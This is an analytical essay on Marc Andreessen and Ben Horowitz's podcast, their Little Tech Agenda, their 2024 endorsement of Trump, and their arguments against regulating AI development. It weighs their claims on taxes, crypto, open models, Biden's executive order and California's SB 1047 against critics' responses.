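# The Ben &amp; Marc Show, the Little Tech Agenda and AI policy

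## The podcast, the Little Tech Agenda and the 2024 endorsement of Trump

The Ben & Marc Show is a podcast by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, in 2009. Andreessen had become famous in the 1990s for the Netscape web browser. Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies, most of which fail, and make their money from the few that grow very large. By 2026 a16z managed more than $90 billion, according to *Marc Andreessen on The Future of Venture Capital*, an episode of 20VC, another investors' podcast, and it had invested in OpenAI, Airbnb, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the weapons maker Anduril. On their show, Andreessen and Horowitz argue that government should leave the development of artificial intelligence largely unregulated. In a July 2024 episode they endorsed Donald Trump for president,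 citing AI as one of their three reasons.

### A show without an interviewer

The list of episodes on a16z's *The Ben & Marc Show* page begins on 2 August 2023 with "Oppenheimer & the Catastrophe of Communism". In the early episodes, the founders mostly talked to each other about subjects including universities, Hollywood, crypto and how to start a company. They took questions from listeners in at least two. Erik Torenberg, a media entrepreneur and then the firm's newest partner, joined as moderator in April 2025 for *How Andreessen Horowitz Disrupted VC & What's Coming Next* (Horowitz, Andreessen and Torenberg, 2025), which covered the firm's early history. He has led most of the conversations since.

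The podcast continues an older practice of reaching the public without going through journalists, which founders call "going direct". The show devoted a segment to the practice in July 2025. In Fortune's *What Marc Andreessen's spirit walk means for crypto* (2024), the writer repeated a former colleague's half-serious description of a16z as a public relations agency disguised as a venture firm, and agreed with it. The article also reported that, well before the endorsement, the firm had quietly hired Republican and Democratic consultants and was holding fundraisers for crypto-friendly candidates. The drawback of going direct for listeners is that two long-standing business partners interviewing each other have no reason to ask awkward follow-up questions, which several claims in the July 2024 episode needed.

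It is unclear whether Andreessen and Horowitz's *The Ben & Marc Show* is still running. In May 2026, the latest episode in its feed was a 15 January conversation with the writer Packy McCormick, which a16z also filed under The a16z Show, the firm's general podcast. The firm has probably let the separate title lapse and moved its founders into the larger show, though one shared episode and a lack of new ones are weak evidence for that.

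### The manifesto of July 2024

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) gave the firm a political programme eleven days before the endorsement. "Little Tech" is their name for technology startups, as opposed to the large established companies called Big Tech.

The Little Tech Agenda argues that the United States led the twentieth century because it was ahead in technology, wealth and military strength, each of which reinforced the other two. It says that universities, government and corporate laboratories all contributed to the technology, but that startups led the way, from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla. It concludes that whatever hurts startups also hurts American power.

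The threat, Andreessen and Horowitz argue, comes from startups that have succeeded and become incumbents, which want to keep what they have. Besides money and customers, incumbents have access to government, and they use it to seek regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. In the founders' words, such companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them". They claim this has led to monopoly and then stagnation in one market after another. As evidence they point to productivity growth, which is lower now than before the 1970s despite fifty years of computers, and to the rising prices of education, health care and housing. This is the weakest step in the argument, because many things changed after 1970 and Andreessen and Horowitz do not show that captured regulators caused the slowdown.

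"The Little Tech Agenda" concludes that bad government policy is now "the #1 threat to Little Tech". It complains that agencies were using investigations and threats against blockchain companies, starting to do the same to AI, pressing banks to drop startups they disliked, and blocking large companies from buying small ones. It also objects to defence and intelligence buyers favouring big contractors, and to a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. Andreessen and Horowitz think startups lose these fights partly because they are not represented in Washington the way big companies are, and say a16z would now represent them. The firm would support politicians who help Little Tech, oppose those who harm it, and work with the undecided, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues".

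The complaint about blocked acquisitions is hard to reconcile with the rest of the agenda. Elizabeth Lopatto, a reporter at The Verge, argued that month in *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* that one can either accept a growing Big Tech or want small firms to compete with it, and that a man who opposes antitrust action while complaining about Big Tech mainly wants to cash out. Her argument is a little too quick, because the hope of selling to Google is one reason people fund startups, so easier sales could lead to more startups. But every such sale also makes an incumbent larger, and the founders do not say how they would weigh one effect against the other. They also have ties to Big Tech, since Andreessen sits on Meta's board.

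*The Little Tech Agenda* mentions AI only three times, though people now remember it as a statement on AI policy. One mention is in its complaint about agencies, and the other two are in passing, among the good things a friendlier government could encourage, such as automated factories and new weapons. It doesn't discuss open models, the dangers of AI, or what a good AI law would look like. The firm filled that gap later, notably in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, where its policy staff, Perault and McCune (2025), argued that rules should address harmful uses and leave the building of models alone.

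### The endorsement and the tax

*Trump Vs. Biden* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024), the episode of 16 July 2024, applied the manifesto to the election. Joe Biden was still the Democratic candidate, and somebody had tried to kill Trump three days earlier. Both hosts chose Trump, and Horowitz apologised to his mother on air. The choice broke with most of Andreessen's past. In the Hoover Institution's *It's Morning Again in America*, an interviewer went through the candidates he had backed before Trump: Bill Clinton, Al Gore, John Kerry, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton, with what Andreessen called "a brief detour to Mitt Romney".

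Andreessen and Horowitz gave tax, crypto and AI as their three grounds for the endorsement. AI took up nearly twenty minutes of the video, crypto about fifteen and tax about thirteen, according to its chapter marks (The Ben & Marc Show, 2024). They ranked the topics differently when describing what moved them. Andreessen called the tax "the final straw", and Horowitz called crypto "probably the most emotional topic". On AI, they mainly attacked Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of very large models to report to the government. Andreessen saw the order as the start of an "OPEC of AI". He also conceded, Lopatto reported, that most voters would think all of this subsidiary to the big issues.

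Americans normally pay tax on a gain only when they sell the asset. The US Treasury's *General Explanations FY2025*, the guide to Biden's budget proposals, described a 25 percent minimum tax on total income, including unrealized gains, for people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen objected that founders would have to pay the tax in cash even though their wealth is on paper.

A founder might own 20 percent of a private company, having paid almost nothing for the shares, and have little other wealth. If new investors buy in at a price that values the company at $2 billion, the founder's stake is worth $400 million on paper. Leaving other taxes aside, a 25 percent tax on that gain is $100 million. The Treasury would have let the founder spread the first bill over nine years, but that is still about $11 million a year, far more than a startup salary, so the founder sells shares. Raising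 $100 million at the same price means selling 5 percent of the company, which cuts the founder's holding from 20 percent to 15. If the valuation rises again, the founder owes more tax. If the company then collapses, the founder will have paid tax on gains never received in cash.

"This makes startups completely implausible," Andreessen concluded, as quoted in Hetzner's Fortune article *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. He expected talented engineers to take jobs at Google instead, and venture capital to end. He also expected later governments to lower the $100 million threshold and raise the rate.

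The founder in this example, however, would probably not have owed the yearly bill. Axios' *The reality of Kamala Harris' plan to tax unrealized capital gains* (2024) explained that the plan largely spared people whose wealth was mostly in private shares. They would instead pay a deferred charge of up to 10 percent of the gain at "exit", when the company is sold or goes public. For this founder the charge would be at most $40 million, on top of the usual tax on the sale, and it would come due when there was cash to pay it. Axios also noted that most money for startups comes from institutions, which an individual income tax does not reach. It conceded to critics that the exemption could tempt founders to keep their companies private, and that lowering the threshold would be easier once Congress had taxed any paper gains. But Congress had shown no interest in passing the plan, and Horowitz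 said on the show that it "probably won't get all the way through the system".

In *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, Azevedo, Scheuer and two colleagues have since tested Andreessen's claim, citing him by name. They used data on roughly 96,000 American startups and 180,000 founders between 1987 and 2021. They found that 84 percent of founders got nothing from the sale or listing of their company, while the top 2 percent took 80 percent of the value. They then calculated the effect of taxing founders' gains as they arose, with no exemption. Founders' ownership at exit would fall by a quarter on average and their average payoff by 15 percent, with much heavier losses at the very top. But such a system could also refund the tax if the gains vanished, and with full refunds the share of founders who got something would rise from 16 to 47 percent. For a cautious person choosing between a startup and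 a salary at Google, that insurance could make the startup more attractive than it is now.

Andreessen was right that such a tax dilutes founders but badly wrong about the size of the effect, at least on these numbers. The result depends heavily on the refunds. When Azevedo and colleagues let founders only carry their losses forward, as real tax codes often do, the insurance mostly disappeared and even cautious founders were worse off. Their main estimates also hold company valuations and investors' contracts fixed, which a real reform would not.

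### Crypto as the precedent

The founders had direct experience with crypto and a lot of money in it. Horowitz described the firm as the largest crypto investor in the world, and it had raised a $4.5 billion crypto fund in 2022. Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) judged that the founders took their frustration over crypto more personally than any other, and noted that not all other crypto investors followed them in backing Trump.

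The legal question is whether a digital token is a security or a commodity. The issuer of a security, such as a share, must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish information for investors. Commodities, such as gold, face lighter rules. The founders complained that the SEC under its chairman, Gary Gensler, would not say in advance which tokens were securities and instead sued companies one at a time. CryptoSlate's *Andreessen, Horowitz criticize Biden's crypto regulations, reveal why they backed Trump* reported that more than thirty a16z companies faced such suits. Andreessen said that in careers of over thirty years, neither man had seen a Wells notice, the letter in which SEC staff warn a company that they intend to recommend charges. Horowitz added that the SEC often lost these cases and that losing hardly mattered. Legal bills can put a startup out of business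 even if it wins in court.

The founders also alleged that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had made it nearly impossible for crypto companies to find a bank. They objected to an SEC accounting bulletin that discouraged banks from holding crypto for customers. Both houses of Congress voted to overturn the bulletin, with some Democratic support, but Biden vetoed the repeal. The founders said Gensler had ignored at least half a dozen requests for a meeting.

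The founders came to expect that regulators would treat AI the same way. In the manifesto, the complaint that agencies were getting permission "to do the same to Artificial Intelligence" directly follows the one about blockchain. The founders concluded from crypto that officials can cripple an industry without any new law. An agency can use old powers and vague rules against one company at a time, and pressure on banks never has to be defended in court. People who believe they have just watched this happen will see a modest reporting rule for AI as the first step toward crippling the industry.

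The parallel was still mostly a forecast in July 2024. Lopatto reviewed what agencies had done about AI. The Federal Trade Commission had warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI could do, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders who use AI that they must give applicants a real reason for a refusal. Neither action looks much like an attempt to cut an industry off from its banks.

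Hetzner noted that the founders left out their own industry's part in causing the crypto crackdown. In late 2022 the exchange FTX collapsed, exposing a huge fraud by its head, Sam Bankman-Fried. A few months later, venture firms helped set off the run that brought down Silicon Valley Bank. Bankman-Fried had been crypto's main ambassador to the Democrats. Newcomer's podcast episode with a political strategist, *Fighting for Pro-Crypto Legislation in Sam Bankman-Fried's Shadow*, described how many Democrats lost faith in the industry after his fall. The government was also suing crypto companies before Biden took office. The SEC's long case against Ripple Labs, for example, began in Trump's first term.

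This objection helps explain the hostility, but it is a weaker defense of the method. Fraud at an exchange is a good reason for strict rules on exchanges, but not for leaving honest companies unsure whether their tokens are legal. The founders had a reasonable complaint on that narrower point.

### Dinner at Bedminster

About ten days before recording the episode, and within days of the manifesto, the founders had a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) reprints parts of their account. Andreessen read out the Republican platform's promise to repeal Biden's executive order and to support "AI development rooted in free speech and human flourishing", and said they had discussed these topics with Trump and "confirmed all this". Horowitz recalled Trump's view as simple: AI is very scary, but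 America has to win because otherwise China will. He preferred this to the White House's more elaborate theories.

Mike Masnick, in the Techdirt article, thinks the founders' real complaint was about access rather than policy. In his account, Biden and Gensler would not meet them, Trump gave them dinner, and they backed the man who listened. He also says Trump rewrote part of his platform after the dinner, but in the words he quotes, the founders are checking a promise, not extracting one. His broader charge is harder to dismiss, though access and policy are difficult to separate when the complaint is partly that a regulator will not tell you the rules.

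Immigration is a better test of the single-issue principle, because the manifesto asks for more high-skilled immigration, which makes it a Little Tech issue by the founders' own definition. Lopatto pointed out that in Trump's first term, the share of H-1B visa applications that the government refused rose from about 13 percent to almost 25 percent in a single year. Many engineers in Silicon Valley depend on these visas. In the endorsement episode, the founders mentioned immigration only in connection with the chart Trump had turned to look at when the gunman fired, so they compared the candidates on only part of their own agenda.

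### Horowitz and Harris

Five days after the episode, Biden left the race and Kamala Harris took his place. On 4 October 2024, Horowitz told his staff by email that he and his wife, Felicia, would make a "significant" donation to support her, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) first reported. CNBC's *Venture capitalist Ben Horowitz says he plans to donate to VP Kamala* (2024) quoted the email as saying that the money would go to "entities who support the Harris Walz campaign".

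Horowitz's main reason for donating to Harris was personal. He and his wife had known her for more than ten years, and he wrote that they were giving "as a result of our friendship". She had also helped the firm with several events in its early days. He still called the Biden administration "exceptionally destructive" to technology, according to MEAWW's *Billionaire donor Ben Horowitz ditching Trump for Harris* (2024), but said his conversations with Harris had encouraged him.

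There were some public grounds for that. Carta's *Harris, Trump compete for startups, corporates, and investors* reported that by September Harris was presenting herself as friendlier to business than Biden and had broken with his plan for higher rates on ordinary capital gains. But in August her campaign had endorsed the budget items that included the tax on unrealized gains, the proposal that Andreessen said had tipped his decision. Friendship would be a strange reason to fund a candidate who supported a tax that would end venture capital, so Horowitz presumably never feared it as much as Andreessen did. He had said on the show that it would probably fail. The gift also lends some support to Masnick's reading, because a politician's willingness to talk again mattered a good deal.

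Andreessen stayed with Trump. After the election he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida estate, advising Trump's circle. By 2026 he sat on the president's council of science advisers, according to his introduction on *Beyond P(doom)*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. The disagreement did not carry over to the show. On 12 November 2024, a week after the vote, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) were hosting together again, discussing in *Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups* what the victory would do for AI, crypto and defence companies.

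## The founders' case against regulating AI development

The attack on Biden's AI policy in the endorsement episode rested on an argument Andreessen made in two essays the year before. He says that rules on building AI would protect the biggest companies, do little for safety and help China, and that the law should instead target people who misuse AI.

### Two essays from 2023

a16z published Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", as Shin (2023) quoted him in Fortune. Much of the essay is about the good AI could do, but its lasting contribution to the policy debate was a theory about the people who want to regulate AI.

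The "Baptists and bootleggers" theory comes from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. As Fortune (2023) summarised it, the Baptists wanted the ban because they believed alcohol was ruining the country, and the bootleggers wanted it because they would get rich selling illegal liquor. In AI, Andreessen's Baptists are the people who sincerely fear the technology, and his bootleggers are "CEOs who stand to make more money if regulatory barriers are erected", as quoted in another Fortune article (2023). He argues that the bootleggers win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive, so even a well-founded campaign ends in a cartel.

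His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". The same banks then grew much larger. This supports his case less than he thinks, because several of them grew by taking over failing rivals in 2008, two years before the Act, and a bank's size doesn't show who wrote the rules. The evidence from AI is better. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told lawmakers in May 2023 that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, but added, "We still need them to comply with things." Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that year that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for keeping the company's work closed.

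Andreessen also denies the danger that worries the Baptists most. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because a model is mathematics and code that people own and control, and it won't come alive "any more than your toaster will". He asks what could prove the fear wrong, and compares those who hold it to an apocalyptic cult. But he accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. His legal proposals depend on both beliefs, because the law can deal with a person who misuses a model, but there may be no such person to find if a model does serious harm that nobody asked for.

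*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) added a moral argument for speed that October. Andreessen endorsed accelerationism, which he defined as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He wrote that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so any slowdown would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". He blamed the shortage of nuclear power on the precautionary principle, the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe.

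Andreessen's argument covers only the harm of delaying AI. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If AI could prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 20,000 more deaths. But the delay would save lives on balance if safety work during that year cut the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than two percentage points. Andreessen leaves out this possible benefit because he regards the disaster as superstition, so the manifesto has little to offer anyone who takes it seriously. His argument is still a useful reminder to people who assume that delay does no harm.

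### Licences and compliance costs

The claim that regulation favours incumbents is mostly about fixed costs. Suppose a law requires audits and reports that cost any developer $2 million a year. A startup that has raised $10 million would spend a fifth of that each year, while a company with $200 billion in revenue would spend 0.001% of its revenue. In his September 2025 episode with McCune, Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, said many of its portfolio companies have no general counsel and nobody who follows legislation. McCune, its head of government affairs, asked how five people in a garage could follow rules written for companies with thousand-person compliance teams.

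A licence would be worse, because a startup could not begin until officials approved it. Perault recalled that people in both government and industry had proposed licences for frontier models, the most capable of their time, along with an international regime like the one for nuclear energy. McCune warned that the United States has built only two or three new nuclear plants in the fifty years since it set up its nuclear regulator, though nobody had intended that. Cheap gas and huge construction overruns were also major reasons. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, called rules of this kind "divergent from 30 to 40 years of policy" at a conference in December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported. Dawn Song, a computer scientist on the same panel, agreed that many proposals were rushed, but she wanted more openness about how companies design models and better monitoring after release.

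Perault doesn't think the obvious fix, exempting small companies, is enough. He said people often try to reassure him that a bill "just applies to three or five companies", and that it doesn't work. The firm wants startups to compete at the frontier, and an exemption for small companies does nothing for a startup that is about to become OpenAI's rival. That is a fair answer, but it covers far fewer companies than the name Little Tech suggests, and startups with enough money to train a frontier model can also pay a lawyer.

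### Regulating use

The firm's alternative is to "regulate use, do not regulate development". Andreessen gives the simplest version of this argument in his 2023 essay. He says hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are already crimes, so the police should try to prevent them and prosecute any they fail to prevent. Congress can ban any harmful use that turns out to be legal. He would also use AI to defend against cyberattacks and disease.

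The laws Perault has in mind are state and federal consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws. An employer who uses AI to reject applicants because of their race breaks the law, just as one who does so without AI would. His main example was Colorado, whose 2024 law requires companies to decide whether their use of AI is "high risk" and, if so, to write impact assessments. He preferred a proposal that would simply have confirmed that using AI to violate the state's anti-discrimination statute is illegal. He also wants more capacity and technical training for enforcement agencies, and a rule that "the AI did it" is no defence. He complained that nearly everyone he talks to still thinks the firm wants no regulation at all, a belief that these proposals contradict.

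To the question of whether this approach means waiting until somebody gets hurt, Perault answered that the legal system usually works that way, and that the alternative resembles punishing people for crimes a computer predicts they will commit. The comparison is poor, because American law requires tests of drugs, aircraft and reactors before anyone uses them, and hardly anyone considers that surveillance. Punishment after the fact also works badly when the damage is much larger than the offender's assets. A startup that contributes to a $10 billion disaster will go bankrupt, and most of the victims will get nothing. Perault did concede much more than Andreessen had in 2023. He said that existing law is "probably not where we end", and that new policy could address marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do.

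The firm was also less supportive of existing law when it applied to training. In comments to the US Copyright Office in October 2023, a16z said that making developers liable for copyrighted works in their training data would "either kill or significantly hamper their development", and that startups could not afford the licences large companies might buy. Courts have since given developers much of what the firm wanted. In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that AI companies' training was fair use, an exception to copyright, though one of them warned that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion. In February 2025, a federal judge in Delaware, Stephanos Bibas, had ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but he noted that the case did not involve generative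 AI. ROSS, a startup, had closed years earlier, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. So far, a16z's prediction looks wrong for the industry as a whole but fairly accurate for small companies.

### Open models, DeepSeek and China

An open model is one that anyone can download, run and modify, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. The firm usually says "open source". Few startups can afford to train a frontier model, but any of them can build on a free one, and free models limit what OpenAI or Google can charge. Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) argued for decentralized AI on the show that April, in *Politics & the Future of Tech*. In Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God*, the writer Packy McCormick said that companies that signed an open letter in favour of open models had committed "a selfish act that also happens to align with the interests of consumers".

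Rules on development are especially hard on developers of open models. They cannot recall copies of a model or monitor how people use them, so a duty to prevent later misuse could amount to a ban. McCune made the same objection to export controls on models, since anyone can download an open release.

The argument ends with China. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, because the Communist Party would use the technology to control its own population and then export the system. He wants the United States to race to win, as he thinks Reagan did against the Soviet Union. McCune said that if America had regulated AI the way it regulated nuclear power, it would lose to China, "full stop".

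The founders' best evidence for their claim about competition came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that reasoned nearly as well as the best American ones. Andreessen called it a "gift to the world", according to a summary in StationLM's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*. In remarks that Coinlive republished, he said this kind of reasoning had been expensive and proprietary six months earlier and was now free. He added that dozens if not hundreds of startups were already rebuilding on DeepSeek or borrowing from it.

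DeepSeek is harder to reconcile with the claim about China. It suggests that restricting American models would not keep the technology from China, as Torenberg and McCune agreed. But DeepSeek caught up while American developers needed no licence and could release open models freely, so regulation can't be the reason the lead shrank. And if a rival can close the gap within months, winning the race is worth less than the founders assume. McCune's argument about market share is stronger. He said other countries will use either American or Chinese products, and every American model that Washington restricts leaves room for a Chinese one. By November 2025 a16z was promoting *David Sacks* (2025), an episode with Trump's AI adviser, with the claim that open source is "America's secret weapon", although anyone in China can download open models too.

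The firm applies the same reasoning to defence, where the incumbents are the big contractors. Its "American Dynamism" practice backs companies such as Anduril. The manifesto says that military strength comes from technological strength, and McCune described the practice's policy work as reforming defence procurement so that the Pentagon buys more from startups. According to a summary of his appearance on a16z's general podcast, Horowitz said that founders who want this business must accept that elected officials and military leaders have legitimate authority over geopolitical decisions.

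The founders tell the Pentagon that AI will decide who holds military power, and they tell regulators that it is ordinary software. Both claims could be true, since software, like a missile, can affect military power without having goals of its own. But an official who believes the first claim has good reason to want to know who is training the most powerful models and how well those developers guard them.

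### From safety to censorship

In *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed on election day, 5 November 2024, a growing conflict over censorship within the AI safety community, the researchers and advocates who work to reduce severe harms from advanced AI. They think AI safety work is turning into censorship, as they believe "trust and safety" work on social media did.

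Andreessen had set out the parallel in his 2023 essay. Social media companies began by removing material that almost everyone wants gone, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. Governments and activists then pressed them to remove hate speech and misinformation, and kept widening the definitions. "The slippery slope is not a fallacy, it's an inevitability," he wrote, and he said he had watched it happen up close. He expects the same people to do this to AI, with worse results, because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". In December 2024 he called AI censorship "a million times more dangerous" than social media censorship, in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*.

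The best reply starts from a distinction in his own essay, where he noted that the people who feared AI would kill everyone were annoyed when others took over their movement to campaign about hate speech and bias. Refusing to explain how to make nerve gas and refusing to discuss an election are different policies, and a law can require a model to do the first without requiring the second. The First Amendment would also block most laws that required the second. Perault himself said that it puts stringent limits on the government's power to regulate misinformation.

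The worry is partly justified. A company can train a model to withhold opinions with the same method it uses to make it withhold weapon recipes, and officials can press for this in private without passing a law. That is a good reason to oppose speech rules and private requests from officials, but a weak reason to oppose testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### The Washington meetings

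The founders' most alarming evidence comes from meetings with Biden officials in Washington in the spring of 2024. In the July episode, they said they had warned officials that regulating the technology itself could mean banning kinds of mathematics. Andreessen then quoted the officials' reply, which he called "verbatim" and which Hetzner's article in Fortune (2024) reprinted. He quoted them as saying that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same to any area of math "leading in a bad direction". Andreessen said he could not tolerate linear algebra, which first-year students learn, becoming a state secret.

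After the election, Andreessen shifted his emphasis to what he said officials planned for AI. In November he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials planned to have a small number of large companies under complete government control and had said "don't even start startups", according to Legal Insurrection (2024), a conservative blog. In December he told The Free Press that officials had advised against funding AI startups and had described AI as "a game of two or three big companies" working closely with the government, a description later reprinted by the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026).

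The two versions don't contradict each other, and part of the second was already there in July, when Horowitz said the White House believed "only a few companies will be able to field big models", as Techdirt quoted him. But by November, what had been the officials' forecast was described as a plan. It is also strange that Hetzner's account of the July episode doesn't mention officials telling investors not to fund startups, which should have been the main point for a venture capital firm explaining its vote. Even a sympathetic listener, in Power Line's *Is it still a conspiracy theory if it's true* (2024), found the Rogan interview "not at all clear" about who had said what.

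McCune said in 2025 that he had been in the meeting and that everything the founders had said about it was "a hundred percent true and accurate". In his own, slightly milder description, very powerful people in the administration thought that only two or three companies would be able to compete, and concluded that those companies needed tight restrictions and would become something like an arm of the government. McCune works for the founders, so his account is better evidence of the general mood than of exactly what was said.

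Altman denied Andreessen's claim in Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*, saying, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." He said that he had been in a room with officials and other companies and that nobody had proposed such an arrangement. He can't know what officials told a16z, and OpenAI would have been one of the protected companies. Still, he wasn't covering for the administration, which he called not very effective. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of The New York Times in March 2025 that he had met Andreessen once, and responded to the claim by pointing to the administration's record on competition.

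*Readout of White House Meeting on Competition Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2024) promised support for small businesses and new entrants and noted that Biden's executive order told agencies to promote competition in AI. But the meeting's guest list supports Perault's complaint that startups have no seat at the table. Of the fourteen outside participants, one came from a company, the review site Yelp, and the rest from advocacy groups and universities.

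Most likely, officials predicted that only a few companies could afford frontier models, said that the government would watch those companies closely, and perhaps told the investors not to expect to compete. Andreessen and Horowitz took this as a plan to create a cartel. Somebody may well have made the remark about physics too, but it was mostly an empty threat. The government can keep nuclear weapons research secret because Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, and no such law exists for AI.

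Biden's executive order of October 2023 was far more modest than what either account of the meetings describes. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, to share the results of their safety tests, and to describe how they protected the model's parameters. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report them. The order did not require anyone to get a licence, and its reporting rule gave officials no power to block a release.

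A training run at the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations would have cost roughly $140 million, before salaries, data or failed attempts. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, the run would take about 70 million chip-hours, which the estimate prices at $2 each. No publicly known model had reached the threshold when the order came out, and no five-person startup was close to doing so.

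The founders could reply that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, the same training run would cost $35 million after four years. That is a good reason to raise the threshold over time, but the companies it covered would still only have to report to the government. The order also required the Commerce Department to study open models, and two weeks after the endorsement episode the department advised against restricting them for the time being.

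The Trump administration later became more closely involved in model releases than it had been under the order. Techdirt described a voluntary scheme in which developers can submit new models up to 30 days before release and the White House tests their cyber abilities against classified benchmarks. The scheme reportedly leaves out open models, but some critics say its secrecy favours larger companies. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company had daily technical discussions about its release, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

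## The critics' case and the dispute over SB 1047

The people Andreessen calls Baptists agree with him that the law should punish anyone who uses AI to do harm. They think it should also place duties on the companies that build the most powerful models, because some harms are too large for punishment to help much. A prison sentence doesn't help the victims of an engineered pandemic, and the threat of prison is unlikely to stop a terrorist who expects to die anyway. Scott Alexander, whose blog Astral Codex Ten has many readers in the AI safety community, argued that if Meta trained a model and al-Qaeda adapted it for terrorism, regulating use would mean regulating al-Qaeda, and he doubted that the group would comply with California law.

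Developers are also the only ones who can look for such dangers in time, since nobody else has the model before its release. They can test it with its safeguards switched off, fix what they find or hold the model back. The largest companies had already promised the White House, and later a summit in Seoul, that they would run safety tests. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, argued in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that the public shouldn't have to depend on promises nobody can enforce. Because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, a rule limited to the most expensive ones would exempt nearly every startup.

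Wiener turned this position into a bill, SB 1047, which he introduced in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group led by Dan Hendrycks, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, endorsed it. Wiener talked about new pathogens and attacks on power grids and banks, and said that "Terminator" risks were not his focus, although many supporters worry most about humanity losing control of AI.

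### What SB 1047 required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The 10^26 figure matches the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further, took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

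The duties concerned "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The term also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other comparably grave harms.

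Under SB 1047, a developer would have to secure a model against theft before training it, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous abilities. The developer would also publish the protocol, minus trade secrets and anything that would endanger the public. Before release, it would have to assess the model, keep records so outsiders could repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would have 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill would also protect employees who reported dangers. Developers would not need a licence or anyone's approval to train or release a model.

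The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. Fines could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million if that compute cost $100 million. But the state could collect them only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic had asked Wiener to limit enforcement in this way. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, judged that the change significantly weakened the bill. The change also moved the bill somewhat closer to a16z's view that the law should step in after harm occurs.

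### a16z's claims and the final text

The firm began campaigning in June 2024 with a podcast episode, *California’s Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024), which urged listeners to read the bill and spread the word. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an edited transcript, the a16z partner Anjney Midha asked Californians to call their assembly members and described the bill as "blatant regulatory capture". According to *Lies and deception*, a hostile account co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, the firm also hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Wiener told Fortune that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is". On 1 July he answered a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator point by point in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), and a16z's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy,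 replied on 2 August. Wiener announced his last major amendments two weeks later, so some of the firm's complaints concern text that never reached the governor.

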